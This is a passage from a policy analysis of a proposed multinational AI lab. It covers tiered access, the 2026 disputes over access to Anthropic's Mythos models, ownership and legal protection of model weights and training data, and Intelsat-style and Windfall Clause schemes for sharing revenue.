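Higher levels brought more staff in the programme's office and more influence over the design, but not control of the software. Britain threatened to pull out in 2006 over access to the technology, and in 2009 an American official said that no partner would receive the source code. Britain and Australia instead share a laboratory in Florida that prepares the data files their aircraft use to recognise threats. This arrangement resembles a right to fine-tune a model without holding its weights.

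Israel did not belong to any of the three levels, but it negotiated the right to install its own electronic warfare equipment. Bargaining power evidently mattered as well as payment. A place in the programme did not guarantee delivery either, and Turkey lost its deliveries when the United States removed it in 2019.

Tiers would be hard to combine with dues based on income. Under the 40% ceiling, C, D and E each pay 60% of what full access is worth to them. If a lower tier were worth only half that full value, all three would lose money by joining. The lab would have to cut their dues, and A and B would have to cover the difference.

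The case for tiers based on security is stronger. The lab could offer every member the same model through hosted access, and give copies of the weights only to members whose data centres passed an inspection. E could then qualify for a copy by improving its security instead of paying more. The inspectors would need to be independent of A, or A could use the inspections as another way to deny copies to the other members.

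### When governments sought restricted models in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. By early June, they had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations without access had to use weaker tools to find flaws in their software. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access to the model so that competition would not be distorted, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

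Governments worked to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic at first refused EU regulators, while three Japanese banks got access after the American treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor. European Commission officials arranged to visit the company in San Francisco in late May (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). Days later, Anthropic was preparing to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would be the first EU body to have it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). On 2 June, the company announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements.

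Ten days after that, the American government put Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to give access to anyone abroad or to foreigners in the United States. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic disputed this reasoning in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that the bypass method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

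The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a joint lab, a similar order from A could stop most of the other members' engineers from working on the model those members were paying for.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone (The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*). At the G7 summit a few days later, leaders discussed exempting a few "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies (Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). The first exemptions went to more than 100 companies and institutions in the United States, which regained Mythos 5 in late June (The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026)). The US government lifted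 the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (MeriTalk).

Access remained uncertain afterwards. In July, a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described officials choosing who could use new models early, a decision companies had previously made. The government finished a framework for such decisions in August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the policy. It was still unclear in October whether the framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments, as Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

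Even close allies could lose access to new models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had tested them, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The US government dropped the request about two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

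The value of access to a model depends on what a government can use instead. For example, OpenAI offered the EU its latest model while Anthropic was still refusing access to its own. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two co-authors call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They expect tighter restrictions on access if that gap grows and progress is fast, and suggest that other countries secure a place in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

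The governments that lost access in 2026 were using a private company's service and had no treaty or share in the models. Members of a joint lab would have a stronger legal claim, but hosted access would still depend on whoever controlled the data centre. The treaty could require A to license all members in advance and limit emergency suspensions to 14 days unless four of the five members voted to extend them. It could also require any suspension to apply to every member, including the one that ordered it. A would then lose the model whenever it cut off E, so it would have a reason to suspend access only when the danger was serious.

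## Who owns the model weights, code and data

The power to sell the lab's models, license them to outsiders or sue if someone steals them normally belongs to their owner, and a right to use the models does not settle who that is. International research projects have detailed ownership rules, but their members wrote them for magnets, patents and software. It is doubtful whether anyone can own a model's weights in the same way.

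### Four sets of ownership rules

If a company in A supplies training software it wrote years ago, the software is background intellectual property and the model the lab trains with it is generated intellectual property. The lab needs rights to both, because it can't retrain the model without the software.

Under ITER's annex on intellectual property, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, whoever creates something owns it. The owner may be a member, one of its companies, or the ITER Organization, which also owns what staff on loan from members produce. Owners must give all members a free and irrevocable licence for publicly funded fusion research. They may charge for commercial fusion use, but must offer members terms at least as good as those they give anyone else. Members must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing to companies outside the membership.

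Background stays with its owner, who must license whatever the reactor needs. Trade secrets are an exception. The ITER Organization may use them to build and run the reactor, but the owner only has to make its best efforts to sell the other members a licence or the finished part. In an AI lab, this exception would cover most of the valuable background, since companies keep their training methods, filtered data and existing weights secret. If the lab started from a model that A's leading company had already trained, the other members might have no rights to that model, even if they had full rights to the new version.

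The Space Station agreement mostly settles which country's law applies. Under the clause in JAXA's *Article 21 Intellectual Property*, anything that happens in a module counts as happening in the country that registered the module. If an American astronaut invents something in Japan's Kibo laboratory, Japanese patent law applies. A joint lab with sites in three countries could use a similar rule to put a whole training run under one legal system. The rule would be harder to adopt on the ground than in orbit, because the other two countries' parliaments would have to accept that their copyright law does not apply in data centres on their own territory.

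Participants in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, own the results they produce. The European Union's (2025) regulation gives the other participants free access to results they need for their part of the project, and access on fair terms to results they need to exploit their own. Participants that create something together and can't separate their contributions own it jointly. Unless they agree otherwise, each owner may grant non-exclusive licences to outsiders after notifying the others and compensating them fairly.

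CERN normally owns what it develops for its research programme. Its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) puts spreading a technology ahead of earning money from it and favours open-source software. It allows exclusive licences when a company has to invest heavily to bring a product to market.

| Rules | Who owns new results | What other participants may do | Defence use |
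|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Whoever creates them | Use them free for public fusion research, and pay for commercial use | Peaceful purposes only |
| Space Station | Depends on national law, which depends on the module | Whatever the partners agree | The module's provider judges whether a use is peaceful |
| Horizon Europe | The participant that creates them | Use them free within the project, and on fair terms afterwards | Civil focus, with some exceptions since December 2025 |
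| CERN | CERN | Apply for a licence, with preference for firms in member states | No transfers for military applications |

CERN's rule on military use is hard to reconcile with its preference for open source, because standard open-source licences let anyone use the code for any purpose. An AI lab would have more trouble with such limits than any of the four. ITER's members can tell whether someone is doing fusion research, but the same AI model can translate documents for a hospital or an army. A licence "for research" or "for civil use" would need much more precise wording, and somebody would have to check how members use the model.

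### Which rights cover model weights

Copyright protects creative work by people, patents protect inventions, and trade secret law protects valuable information that its holder keeps secret. The EU and Britain also have a database right, which protects investment in collecting data. The table draws mainly on Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide in which law firms describe the law in each jurisdiction.

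| | Copyright in weights | Patent on weights alone | Database right | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unlikely | Unlikely | Does not exist | Yes, if kept secret |
| European Union | Doubtful | No | Arguable but weak | Yes, if kept secret |
| United Kingdom | Doubtful | Unlikely | Arguable but weak | Yes, if kept secret |
| Japan | Ordinarily none | No | Does not exist | Yes, if kept secret |

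It is doubtful that copyright protects model weights, because a computer calculates them, even though engineers choose the data and settings. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) compares weights with AI-generated images, which the US Copyright Office has refused to protect because they have no human author. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. Nobody has tested whether weights qualify, and the government has proposed removing this protection, according to Chambers.

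Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* calls the EU database right a strong candidate for protecting model weights. A developer would have to show substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the database's contents. But the EU's top court has ruled that money spent on creating data doesn't count, and training looks more like creating numbers than collecting them. The right also belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so a treaty organisation with members elsewhere might not qualify.

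A patent can cover a method or system that uses the weights. In published examples described by Chambers, Japan's patent office says a trained model can be an invention if the application explains how it makes a computer perform specific operations, but not if it presents the model as a bare set of parameters. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in *Emotional Perception* (2026) that a neural network is a computer program, but that a system containing one can still pass the first test for a patent. *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (Chiruvolu, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that wider patent protection in Britain and the EU may be drawing some companies away from secrecy. A frontier lab would probably hesitate to apply for a patent, because the application has to explain how the invention works.

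### Other people's rights in the training data

Authors and publishers may have a claim on the weights even if the lab does not. In November 2025, London's High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of an image generator did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were copies. The cases involved different models and facts, but a lab that sent the same weights to both countries could face a claim in only one of them. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

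The EU's top court may not soon settle whether training a model on press articles infringes publishers' rights. A Hungarian court asked it this question in *Like Company v Google*, but the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended in November 2026 that it decline to answer because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), which does not bind the court, nevertheless treats training as involving copying.

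The rules on copying works for training also depend on the country and on what kind of organisation the lab is.

- Japan allows copying for training, including by companies, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.
- The EU lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research, even if the owner objects. Others may copy only if the owner has not opted out (Chambers).
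- Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research.
- American courts decide case by case whether copying is "fair use". In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a judge accepted training on lawfully acquired books but not the keeping of pirated copies, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion.

A joint lab could therefore lose some of its freedom to use data when it starts selling its models. In Britain, even research aimed at later commercial use may fall outside the exception. American law is also unsettled. An appeals court has since ruled against a legal research company that had used a rival's material, but stressed that the case did not concern generative AI (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

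### Secrecy when five governments hold copies

Trade secret protection is the only one of these rights that clearly covers weights in all four jurisdictions. The holder must take reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, such as encrypting them and restricting access. The law does not stop anyone from independently training a similar model. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, says this protection could be particularly effective when outsiders see only the system's output. A lab that gives each member a copy of the weights loses much of that advantage.

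Suppose each of five members has a 2% chance each year of letting the weights leak. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%,

and over three years it is 26%. If the weights then spread publicly, the secret is gone for everyone. A court can punish the thief, but it can't make the weights secret again. The lab may also have to prove that all five members took reasonable care, so a careless ministry in E could weaken a lawsuit in A. Splitting the key to stored copies, as discussed earlier, would reduce this risk, but only while nobody is running the model.

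Freedom of information laws create a further risk for public bodies. Britain and the EU both have exemptions for commercial secrets, but officials have to apply them to each request, and the EU's exemption does not apply when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The lab's treaty could exclude the weights from such requests.

Japan protects data that a holder regularly supplies to selected users under electronic access controls, even if the data is not a trade secret. A joint lab that sends weights to five governments would fit that description, but the protection applies only under Japanese law.

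Contracts can fill some of the gaps by stating who may run, change or pass on a model, but they bind only the parties that sign them. If someone steals E's copy and sells it to a company that has signed nothing, the lab can't sue that company for breach of contract. It would have to rely on trade secret law and show that the company knew, or should have known, that the weights were stolen.

Governments, unlike companies, can change the law. The treaty could require each member to make unauthorised copying of the lab's weights illegal and to let the lab sue in that member's courts. This would create the property right that existing rules do not provide, though a company in a non-member country could still ignore it.

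### What public model projects chose

Several publicly supported projects have avoided most of these problems by publishing their models.

| Project | Who is behind it | Licence | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, an open collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers with no legal identity of its own | Free use, except for a list of harmful uses | Partly published |
| Apertus (2025) | Two Swiss federal universities and their national supercomputing centre | Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use | Public data, leaving out websites that have opted out, with tools for rebuilding the collection |
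| OpenEuroLLM (begun in 2025) | About 20 European universities, companies and computing centres | Open models promised | Open data promised |

BigScience tried to keep some control over BLOOM after publishing it. The licence requires anyone who passes on the model, or one derived from it, to impose the same restrictions. But if nobody owns copyright in the weights, those restrictions may bind only people who have accepted the licence as a contract. The Swiss developers gave up such control and concentrated on the training data. When a website had opted out of AI training, they removed its pages even from copies collected before the opt-out.

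OpenEuroLLM's membership is the closest to that of a multinational lab. The EU pays more than half of its €37.4 million budget, and under the EU's standard grant terms the participants own what they produce. The five-member lab would spend that budget in about six hours. These projects show that public bodies will give away models that cost modest sums to build, but governments that had spent $60 billion might well refuse to share theirs with rivals.

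### Three designs for a joint lab

| | The lab owns everything | Members own jointly | The lab publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may fine-tune | Members with a licence to do so | Every member | Anyone |
| Who may sell access | The lab, and members with a commercial licence | Every member, on terms the owners agree | Anyone |
| Who may use it for defence | Members, if their licence allows it | Every member, unless they agree on a ban | Anyone |
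| Who may sue over misuse | The lab | Often only all the members together | Hardly anyone |

If the lab owns everything, it can license each use separately. E's justice ministry might receive the right to fine-tune the model on E's laws, and a company in C might buy the right to sell a medical service based on it. The members could ban defence use, as ITER does, or allow it for every member. A ban would be hard to enforce once B's army had a copy, because the lab could not see what the army did with it. If the lab kept the model on its own servers and gave members remote access, it could at least monitor use.

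A single owner can also sue a thief without first getting five governments to agree. Suing a member government is harder, because states are often immune from lawsuits in each other's courts. Any binding arbitration under the treaty should therefore cover intellectual property.

Joint ownership gives small members much more power. Under Horizon Europe's default rule, E, which pays only 1.7% of the dues, could license the model to a company outside the membership if it notified and compensated the other members. In the United States, each owner of a joint patent can normally license it without asking the others, while Britain and Japan require their consent. American courts usually require all the owners to join a lawsuit over the patent. In 1998 Ethicon lost its patent case against U.S. Surgical on appeal because a co-owner had given U.S. Surgical a licence and refused to join the suit. A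 company that had copied the lab's technology could similarly try to buy a licence from the most willing member.

Members that choose joint ownership therefore need to agree on detailed rules in advance. The model supplier contract used by Fusion for Energy, ITER's European agency, requires a separate co-ownership agreement whenever the agency and a contractor jointly own the results. Five governments would also have to decide whether member A could outvote the others, and what happens if two members want to sell competing services.

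Publishing the model is the simplest design to run. Nobody has to ask permission to fine-tune it, and no member can cut off another's access. But companies outside the membership could sell the model without paying for its development, and foreign armies could use it. Copyright owners could still sue over the training data. The lab could not withdraw the model if it later proved dangerous.

A sensible compromise would be for the lab to own its newest models, give every member an irrevocable licence to use them, and publish its safety tests and older models. Members would keep their right to use the newest models even if they quarrelled, and only the lab could license those models to outsiders. The treaty would have to settle separately how to share licence income and what a departing member keeps.

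### Inventions made with the model

Suppose a researcher from D asks the lab's model to find a better battery material, and it does. American patent law requires a human inventor. According to Chambers, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidelines in November 2025 on inventions made with AI assistance. The researcher can be the inventor if they worked out the material and used the model as a tool. If the model did everything important, there may be no inventor, in which case nobody could patent the material. The European Patent Office and courts in Britain and Japan have also refused to accept an AI system as an inventor.

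The choice of ownership rules matters when there is a human inventor. If D had lent the researcher to the lab, the lab would own the invention under a rule like ITER's, but the researcher's institution in D would probably own it under a rule like Horizon Europe's. Staff should record what they contributed, because a patent could otherwise fail years later. If nobody can patent an invention, the lab could keep it secret or publish it. Publication would normally stop others from patenting it later.

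The host country might also try to keep an invention secret for national security reasons. Under the Space Station agreement, a partner can't use its secrecy laws to stop a foreign inventor working in its module from applying for a patent in another partner country, provided that country can also keep the application secret. A joint lab with its main site in country A would need a similar clause. Without one, A could block patents on work the other members' researchers did there.

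### Models trained on the lab's outputs

A member without access to a model's weights can still copy much of what the model can do by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. If a million answers cost three cents each, D could collect them for $30,000. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, but D would control it and could keep using it if the lab cut off access.

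Existing law offers little protection against distillation. Answers that a model generates without enough human input have no copyright in the United States, and trade secret law generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product. Mondaq's *Can you keep an AI secret?* lists distillation among the methods people use to extract trade secrets from AI systems, so a lab might still have a claim if a customer broke its rules or got around its safeguards. Companies mostly rely on contracts that forbid customers to train competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had broken such terms.

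BigScience's licence treats a model trained on BLOOM's outputs as a derivative, subject to the same restrictions. A joint lab could do likewise and let members distil the model for their own use, but not for sale. It could detect some violations by watching for unusually large or systematic sets of questions. But with a copy of the weights, D could generate the answers on its own chips, and the lab would have no record of them.

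## Dividing revenue and windfall gains

If a lab owns its models and licenses them to outsiders, its members need a rule for sharing the income. The best-documented example of such sharing is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964. Its members invested in a common system, paid to use it and earned a return until they turned Intelsat into a company in 2001.

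### How Intelsat tied ownership to use

Governments signed Intelsat's main treaty. Each government then either signed a separate operating agreement or chose a telecommunications company to sign it. Those who signed the operating agreement supplied the money and received the income. The American signatory was COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 law.

The permanent rules are in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) and the operating agreement attached to it, which took effect in 1973. Each signatory's investment share followed its use of the satellites over the previous six months:

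investment share = signatory's daily charges for use ÷ all signatories' daily charges.

The smallest share was 0.05%. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March and whenever a member joined or left. A signatory whose share was about to rise could stay at its old level only if others agreed to take more.

After each recalculation, the members whose shares had grown bought the difference from those whose shares had shrunk. The price was the original cost of Intelsat's assets, less depreciation and debts. COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994) puts the owners' equity at about $1,687 million at the end of 1993. COMSAT's share fell from 21.8% to 20.2% in March 1994, so at that valuation the other members owed it about $27 million.

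The interim rules of 1964 based ownership shares on estimates of telephone traffic, and the shares drifted away from actual use. In the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), negotiators argued that adjusting the shares regularly would stop the gap from growing and greatly reduce payments between members.

Intelsat charged everyone the same price for the same type of service, and set its prices to cover running costs, depreciation and a return on members' capital. It first used its revenue to pay running costs and keep a working reserve. It then repaid capital in line with depreciation, settled with members that had left, and distributed the rest as the return. The target return was 14% in the late 1980s (Johnson 1988, *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment*) and, according to COMSAT, 16% to 18% before tax in 1993.

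Suppose the system has $1,000 million of capital and $250 million of yearly costs, and pays a 14% return. It then has to charge $390 million a year. A member with 10% of the use and 10% of the capital pays $39 million and gets $14 million back, a net cost of $25 million. If the return rises to 20%, the member pays $45 million and gets $20 million back, so its net cost is still $25 million. The rate matters only to members whose share of the capital differs from their share of the use, and to outsiders, who pay the return without receiving any. COMSAT had a net gain of $26 million in 1993, after its own charges.

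### Votes, earnings and privatisation

Intelsat's interim rules gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5% as others joined, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% for the budget and a few other matters. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%.

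From 1973, votes on Intelsat's board followed investment shares, with a few adjustments, but no member could hold more than 40%. The other members divided any excess equally. In the five-member lab, the same cap would cut A's votes from 50% to 40% and give each of the others 2.5 points, raising E from 1.7% to 4.2%. Intelsat's board could pass a decision with two-thirds of the votes and at least four members in favour, or with all but three members in favour, however many votes they held. The second route would make no sense in a lab of five, because any two members could pass a decision.

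Intelsat earned $504 million on revenue of $1.1 billion in 2000, according to SpaceNews. COMSAT held 19% of Intelsat in 1996, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). A 19% share of the 2000 profit would have been worth about $96 million, and the minimum share about $250,000.

By then, rival satellites and undersea cables had forced prices down in rich countries. Intelsat could not charge poor countries more to make up for it, so rich members had less reason to keep the arrangement. All 144 member governments approved privatisation in November 2000 (SpaceNews), and the signatories received shares in the new company. In 2004 investors agreed to buy it for $18.75 a share, or about $5 billion including debt (Satellite Today, *Intelsat’s Buyers Eye Cash Flow*, 2004). Lockheed Martin, which had taken over COMSAT, owned 24%, worth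 roughly $700 million.

### Why AI use is harder to measure

Full-time telephone and data circuits brought in 82% of Intelsat's revenue in 1987. A circuit open for a day is the same product for every customer, and Intelsat and its customers could both count the days. An AI model's answer to a question may correct a comma or identify a new drug, but the lab's bill would be similar for both. If a member runs its own copy of the weights, the lab has no questions from it to count.

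Even circuits became a poorer measure of use over time. Johnson describes equipment that let several conversations share one circuit, so calls could increase while measured use stayed flat. Similarly, a ministry could ask an AI model a question once and reuse the answer many times. Johnson also found that members tended to overestimate future traffic, so a lab that fixed shares based on expected use might set them wrongly.

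Intelsat's method of rebalancing would cause a further problem because it valued assets at cost. A satellite is worth roughly what it cost, but a model may be worth far more. Suppose the lab spends $25 billion training a model that turns out to be worth $500 billion, and D's share rises from 6.7% to 10%. D would pay about $0.8 billion for its extra stake in the model at cost, compared with about $17 billion at market value. Members could use market value instead, but they would have to agree on it every year.

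### The Windfall Clause

Intelsat's rules divided a steady, moderate income. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a rule for profits that nobody has yet made, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profit if it became enormous compared with the world economy. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expanded the idea into a report of the same name. The report concentrates on private companies, but its definition of a firm includes nations and groups of researchers, so a joint lab could make the same promise.

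The clause works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each additional slice of profit. The table applies the suggested rates to a lab that earns $2.4 trillion in a year when the world economy is worth $120 trillion, about its present size.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
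| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

The lab would give away about a tenth of its profit, so the members would still need a rule for dividing the remaining profit of over $2.1 trillion. The 1% bracket raises little money, but O'Keefe and colleagues include it so that signatories show they intend to pay and test the system before they owe large sums.

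*The Windfall Clause* argues that companies can afford to promise a share of windfall profits because such profits are so unlikely. In its example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs about $650 million today, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The low probability also helps directors justify the promise to shareholders under American law.

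The argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. At a 10% chance, the same promise costs $6.5 billion, and more if the profit comes sooner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives another reason to sign early. In its model of a race between developers, a clause agreed before anyone has a clear lead can make development fully safe and raise every company's expected payoff. Sharing the windfall leaves each company less to gain by cutting corners on safety. A company already far ahead has much less reason to agree.

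### What companies have done since

No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns, under which any profit above the cap would have gone to the company's non-profit parent. When OpenAI removed the cap, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. The foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

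A stake like the OpenAI Foundation's 26% can bring in more than the Windfall Clause would. If OpenAI earned $2.4 trillion and paid it all out as dividends, the foundation would receive $624 billion, compared with $251 billion under the clause. On a profit of $100 billion, the foundation would receive $26 billion and the clause would yield nothing. But new share issues reduce the foundation's percentage, and OpenAI does not have to pay dividends. The foundation has committed $25 billion, with no fixed deadline, to health and to making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

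Other ideas remain proposals. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policies for governments to consider, including taxes on the output of AI models and national funds that hold shares in AI companies. It did not promise a share of its own profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) also discusses taxes, but reports a concern that they may not be enough if a few labs collect most of the gains.

### Minerals and genes from the ocean

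Governments have tried before to agree on how to divide windfall gains. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and made a new body, the International Seabed Authority, responsible for sharing the proceeds fairly. Industrial countries disliked the terms, which included compulsory technology transfers, and governments rewrote them in 1994, before any mining had begun.

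The Authority's finance committee has since studied population-based formulas that give poorer countries more per person, and has considered putting the money into a common fund instead. In 2025, more than four decades after the convention, members had still not agreed on a formula or on what mining companies should pay. That April the United States, which never joined, moved to speed up seabed licences under its own law, and a mining company applied for one within days.

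One part of the convention does have a fixed formula, which covers minerals and oil from the outer continental shelf, more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site, 1% of the value in the sixth, and one percentage point more each year until the rate reaches 7%. The payment is based on production instead of profit, so creative accounting can do less to reduce it. But no state had made a payment by 2025, so this rule is untested too.

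The high-seas treaty was agreed in 2023 and came into force in January 2026. It covers genetic material from marine life, which companies might use in medicines. Its members postponed the hardest question, which was how to share the revenue. For now, developed countries pay into a fund each year, at half of what they owe towards the treaty's budget. Members can later replace this with a share of sales or other payments, by a three-quarters vote if they can't reach consensus. A country that objects can delay the change for itself by up to four years. A joint lab could copy this approach and start with a small payment that doesn't depend on estimates of future profits.

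### Five ways to divide the same profit

To compare the main principles, suppose A has 400 million people, B 700 million, C 100 million, D 200 million and E 100 million. A accounts for 45% of the lab's use, B 25%, C 8%, D 20% and E 2%. For need, each member's population counts for more if its people are poorer:

weight = population × (average income per head ÷ member's own income per head).

The first figure in each cell is a member's payment, in billions of dollars, if the lab makes a profit of $6 billion after all its costs. The figure in brackets is the payment as a percentage of the member's economy if the profit is $2.4 trillion.

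| Principle | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 3.0 (4%) | 2.0 (4%) | 0.5 (4%) | 0.4 (4%) | 0.1 (4%) |
| Use | 2.7 (4%) | 1.5 (3%) | 0.5 (4%) | 1.2 (12%) | 0.1 (5%) |
| Population | 1.6 (2%) | 2.8 (6%) | 0.4 (3%) | 0.8 (8%) | 0.4 (16%) |
| Need | 0.6 (1%) | 2.8 (6%) | 0.2 (2%) | 1.2 (12%) | 1.2 (46%) |
| Equal per state | 1.2 (2%) | 1.2 (2%) | 1.2 (10%) | 1.2 (12%) | 1.2 (48%) |

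If the profit is $6 billion, dividing it in proportion to investment is the most sensible option. Every member gets back a tenth of its dues and has a reason to keep paying them. Under equal shares, E would receive $1.2 billion after paying $1 billion in dues, while A would recover only 4% of what it paid. Sharing by population would give each person $4, which is too little to justify annoying the largest contributors.

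Dividing profit among members in proportion to their use works for a modest surplus only if they pay for that use, as they did at Intelsat. If queries are free, a member could increase its share of the profit by sending pointless ones.

If the profit were $2.4 trillion, dividing it by investment would give A $3,000 per person and E $400, although E's people are far poorer. Dividing it by population would give everyone $1,600. Equal shares per country or division by need would give E nearly half the value of its economy in a single year, more than most governments could spend well. Both rules would also encourage countries to split up or small ones to apply for membership. The Shapley value would not be an easy solution either, because nobody could check the estimates it relies on.

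A large contributor can also accept more sharing when the gain is vast. Suppose the members divide the first $120 billion by investment, and everything above it half by investment and half by population. A receives $934 billion instead of the $1,200 billion it would get by investment alone, which is still about 31 times its dues, and E receives $97 billion instead of $40 billion. A $6 billion profit would still be divided entirely by investment. This rule is probably the best of these options for a treaty, because members can sign it without agreeing on how likely a windfall is.

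All five principles leave out non-members, who make up more than four-fifths of the world's people. The value of training data comes from centuries of human work, as *Democratising AI* points out, so some non-members helped to create the model. A payment like the one in the Windfall Clause could go to non-members before the members divide the rest.

### When the profit appears somewhere else

A lab that sells its model to members at cost makes no profit, however much the members' companies earn from it. Something similar happened at Intelsat. GAO cites an analysis which found that signatories generally charged their own customers large markups on Intelsat services, in addition to earning a return on their capital. The money from these markups never appeared in the common accounts, so the other members had no share in it.

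Income-based dues would recover very little of a member's windfall. If the model helped A's economy grow from $30 trillion to $40 trillion while the other members' economies did not grow, A's share of the dues would rise from 50% to 57%. A would pay another $4.3 billion a year on a gain of $10 trillion. The members could demand a share of the extra growth, but nobody could say how much of it came from the lab.

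The lab would do better to charge for use, regardless of who makes the profit. It could set one price for members and outsiders, as Intelsat did, or take a percentage of sales by companies that build services on its model. A 5% charge on $500 billion of sales would bring in $25 billion even if every company moved its profits to a tax haven. But the charge would make the services more expensive, and the lab could collect it reliably only while it ran the model itself. With copies of the weights in five countries, the lab would depend on members to report their own companies' sales.

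Private companies that sign the Windfall Clause could also use strategic accounting to move profits out of its reach, a danger that O'Keefe and colleagues concede. They accept that taxing windfalls may be better overall, but argue that a tax needs a political majority while a clause needs only a company's consent, and that a clause can send money across borders more easily. The clause has another advantage for a joint lab, because the treaty would probably exempt the lab itself from tax.

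### Whether anyone would pay after a windfall

Members who agree to share a windfall while it looks unlikely may break that promise once it arrives. In the example above, if A hosted the lab and kept the entire $2.4 trillion, it would gain nearly $1.5 trillion in one year by breaking the treaty. Even if the other members held a full year of A's dues as a deposit, they could recover only 2% of that gain.

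The problem can arise over small sums, as it did with Intelsat's successor. After 2001, governments kept a small organisation, ITSO, to make sure the company went on serving every country, and the company had to fund ITSO. The two sides were supposed to negotiate the amount in good faith, based on ITSO's past spending. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) says that Intelsat refused to use this formula and chose a much lower figure. This is only ITSO's account, and ITSO admits that the contract left room for negotiation. According to ITSO, the satellite company SES bought Intelsat in July 2025 and took over its obligations.

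Precise wording would make a commitment easier to enforce against a company, provided that somebody can sue. Under the Windfall Clause, the company would contract with the body that distributes the money, which would have the right to sue and a strong reason to do so. Millions of individual beneficiaries would find it much harder to sue. The choice of law also matters. *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies differences between English and Delaware company and contract law that could make a clause difficult to enforce in Britain. These safeguards would do little against a government that can change its own law.

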